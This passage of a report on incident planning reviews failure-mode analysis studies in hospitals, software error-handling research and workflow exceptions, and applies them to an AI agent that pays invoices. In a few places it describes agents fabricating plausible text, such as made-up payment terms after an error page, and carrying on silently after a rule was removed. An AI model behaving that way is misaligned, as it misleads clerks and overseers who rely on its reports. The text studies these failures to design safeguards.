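Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared such lists for two antibiotics with reported incidents. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did the same for lung radiotherapy, and Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, for radiotherapy more generally:

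| Study | Relevant incident reports | Already on the list | Examples of what the list missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 (59%) | omitted doses |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 (66%) | delays, missed scans |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 91 (68%) | duplicate patient records, wrongly documented doses |

The antibiotic study doesn't really test prediction, because the incidents happened between January 2006 and January 2009 and the teams met in 2009. The teams still left out omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the two hospitals' reports.

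Kornek and colleagues did test prediction, because they made their list before collecting 15 months of reports. But 68 of the 91 matches concerned one problem, organs that staff had mislabelled, wrongly outlined or left out during treatment planning. The list covered only 23 of the other 65 reports (35%). Coverage was also low when counted by kind of failure. Eleven of the 23 listed kinds occurred, and the researchers added 16 more from the unmatched reports, so the original list had about 41% of the 27 kinds that occurred. As with coverage and completeness in event logs, a list can include the common failures and still lack most kinds.

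All four hospitals in these studies were analysing work they already did. A company launching its first agent has less experience to draw on, so its list may well be worse.

The lists tended to leave out failures where something doesn't happen. Gilmore and Rowbottom report that their team concentrated on wrong actions and paid less attention to delays and omissions. Wu's largest class also includes steps that nobody carried out. Process mining could help because one rule can catch many kinds of omission. For example, a company could require every invoice it receives to be paid or rejected within 30 days. The rule would flag an invoice whether the agent lost it in a restart or is waiting for a reply that will never come. It would miss only invoices that never entered the log.

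The risks a team finds also depend on where it draws the boundary of its assessment. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), two teams of five assessed the same blood-thinner clinic on the same day using different methods. One team found 72 risks and the other found 61, and each list contained fewer than half of the risks on the other.

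The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many risks both teams missed. Counting partial matches as half, the lists share about 23 risks, so the first team found 23/61, or 38%, of what the second team found. If it found the same share of all risks, the total is 72/0.38 ≈ 190, of which about 80 are on neither list. The true number could be higher, because both teams used the same process map and facilitators, which probably made their lists more alike.

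That map covered only steps under the clinic's control. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients moved between services, and both lists left out most of these risks. An invoice company that maps only its agent's steps could similarly overlook what happens between the agent and the bank.

The usual scoring method can also rank the most severe failures below minor ones. It multiplies the three scores, each from 1 to 10. In the lung radiotherapy study, treating the wrong patient scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, because it was rare and easy to detect, while a small positioning error scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252. A team that prepared only for the highest-scoring failures would have no response ready if it treated the wrong patient. Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer to rank by severity first.

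### Errors that programmers expected

The hospital studies mostly measure whether a list contained the cause. Ordinary software provides better evidence on whether the response works. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for handling data across many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users:

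| What turned the fault into a catastrophe | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut everything down over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmers had left the response unfinished | 2% |
| The response was wrong in a way that basic testing would have exposed | 23% |
| The response failed in a complex situation that the programmers hadn't foreseen | 34% |
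| Something other than error handling | 8% |

In the first five rows, which make up 92% of the catastrophes, the software had signalled an error that need not have been serious. Programmers had written code to check for the error in all but one case. So in most of these catastrophes, the error was on the list and the trigger fired, but the response failed. In one case, the response contained little more than a log message and the note "TODO", and the failure took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

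People can also foresee an error but not the situation in which it occurs. One system was sensibly designed to stop using damaged copies of data. Then a computer with faulty memory reported damage in almost everything it read. The system accepted the reports without checking the copies and marked good data as lost for everyone.

Yuan and colleagues point out that their sample leaves out the many errors that software handled correctly, so the 92% doesn't mean that responses to errors usually fail. Wu's sample similarly leaves out the faults that checks caught.

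Agents depend on the same kind of error-handling code. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) lists 34 reports in which users got an error message instead of a normal reply, and 33 in which an agent kept repeating an action. In one case, the model left out a required detail when it called a tool, and the user saw only a line of programming jargon.

Agents can also fail in a new way, because a language model can turn an unhandled error into plausible text, as with the invented platform crisis. If an invoice agent searches for a contract and gets an error page, it might report made-up payment terms, and a clerk would have no reason to look for an error.

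The main remedy here too is to take each response and create the situation that triggers it. The company could pay a test invoice twice and see whether the refund request goes out, or restore a backup and compare it with the bank statement. The test has to resemble real use. Google describes a Calendar outage in which plenty of testing didn't help because the tests followed a different path from real use.

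Agents need to be tested more times than ordinary software. About 74% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied were certain to occur given the right sequence of inputs, whereas an agent may succeed once and fail the next time with the same inputs. A recovery that works 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three tests in a row.

### Expected and unexpected exceptions

Researchers on workflow software, which passes tasks from one person or program to the next, encountered this problem in the 1990s. *Workflow Recovery Framework for Exception Handling* (Mourão and Antunes, 2003) describes a 1995 classification that separates technical failures from expected and unexpected exceptions. An expected exception is one that designers can predict although it isn't part of the normal process. For instance, if a customer crashes a rental car, the company has to rearrange the car's later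 bookings. An unexpected exception arises when the process model no longer fits reality, for example because the rules have changed. This kind of exception usually halts the process until a person steps in.

That halt is useful because it alerts people to a problem. An agent may carry on instead, as the support agents did when researchers deleted the relevant rule. Replacing fixed software with an agent could therefore make unexpected exceptions harder to notice.

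Mourão and Antunes (2005), in *A Collaborative Framework for Unexpected Exception Handling*, treat the two kinds as ends of a continuum. They note that designers deliberately leave some predictable exceptions out of the model to keep it simple. If an incident is missing from a plan, someone may still have foreseen it and decided that it wasn't worth preparing for.

Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede state in *Workflow Exception Patterns* that designers can specify responses only for expected types of exception. But the five types they list are broad: a failed task, a missed deadline, an unavailable resource, an outside signal and a broken constraint. These describe what software can detect, whatever the cause, so an invoice that misses its deadline for an unforeseen reason will still set off the same trigger.

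### Limiting damage without knowing the cause

A plan may not need to foresee the cause of a failure if it limits the damage. Mace (2020) argues this for online services in *Generic mitigations*. A *generic mitigation* is a response that works for many kinds of outage before anyone fully understands them, such as returning to the last working version, moving traffic elsewhere or isolating the affected part. Staff can then investigate the cause once users are protected.

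A company that uses an agent to pay invoices could pause the agent, give the work back to clerks, or cap the agent's total daily payments. Suppose a wrong exchange rate makes the agent overpay foreign suppliers by 5%. A cap of $200,000 a day on these payments would limit the overpayment to about $9,500 a day, whatever caused the error.

The total still depends on how long the error lasts. If the company pays suppliers every day and notices the error after 60 days, the length of Wu's longest silent failure, it could overpay by about $570,000. If someone compares the payments with the invoices every week, it could overpay by at most about $67,000. Silent failures are the hardest case for this approach because somebody has to notice the error before they know to press the pause button.

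Mace also warns that staff need some idea of what kind of failure they face, because moving traffic away from a faulty release only helps until the same release reaches the new location. A response that nobody practises probably won't work when needed.

Generic responses mean the 20% in the first example could understate the plan's value. If the daily cap or a pause had contained 6 of the 16 incidents with unlisted causes, the plan would have helped in 14 of the 40 incidents, or 35%.

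### Updating the plan from incidents

A company can add each new incident to its plan. Kornek and colleagues expanded their list from 23 entries to 39 this way, and Gilmore and Rowbottom added four to theirs. Neither group measured whether the longer list anticipated later incidents better.

Wu's record offers some evidence that updating prevents repeats. Two days after Wu fixed a bug in one place, the same mistake appeared in eight others. Wu turned some lessons into automatic scans of the whole system and recorded no repeats of those mistakes, although the study was too short to rule out later ones. Meanwhile, new forms of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate.

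The benefit therefore depends on how many failures are repeats. If the new checks block 87% of repeats, next year's total falls by about 44% if half of the failures would have been repeats, and by about 17% if a fifth would have been.

Whether a failure counts as a repeat depends on how broad the categories are. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents into broad types of failure, and 23 further incidents all fitted those types. The types may be nearly complete, although a sample of 23 is still compatible with up to 12% of incidents not fitting any of them. But incidents of the same type can need different checks. A wrong exchange rate and a double payment are both payment errors, but a rule against paying twice won't catch a wrong exchange rate.

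New checks can also cause failures. Wu reports that a repair for one silent failure made about twenty scripts stop midway, and that a program for keeping settings consistent caused three incidents. Another 67 checks ran no code because of a mistake, so they passed every time for months. Wu found them only when a deliberately introduced fault failed to set off a new check.

Updating the plan also requires someone to report the incident. In the lung radiotherapy study, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports, and doctors filed none. At an invoice company, clerks may correct the agent's mistakes without telling anyone. If the software records the corrections, an analyst can find them in the event log as repeated matches or changed amounts, and add the mistakes to the plan.
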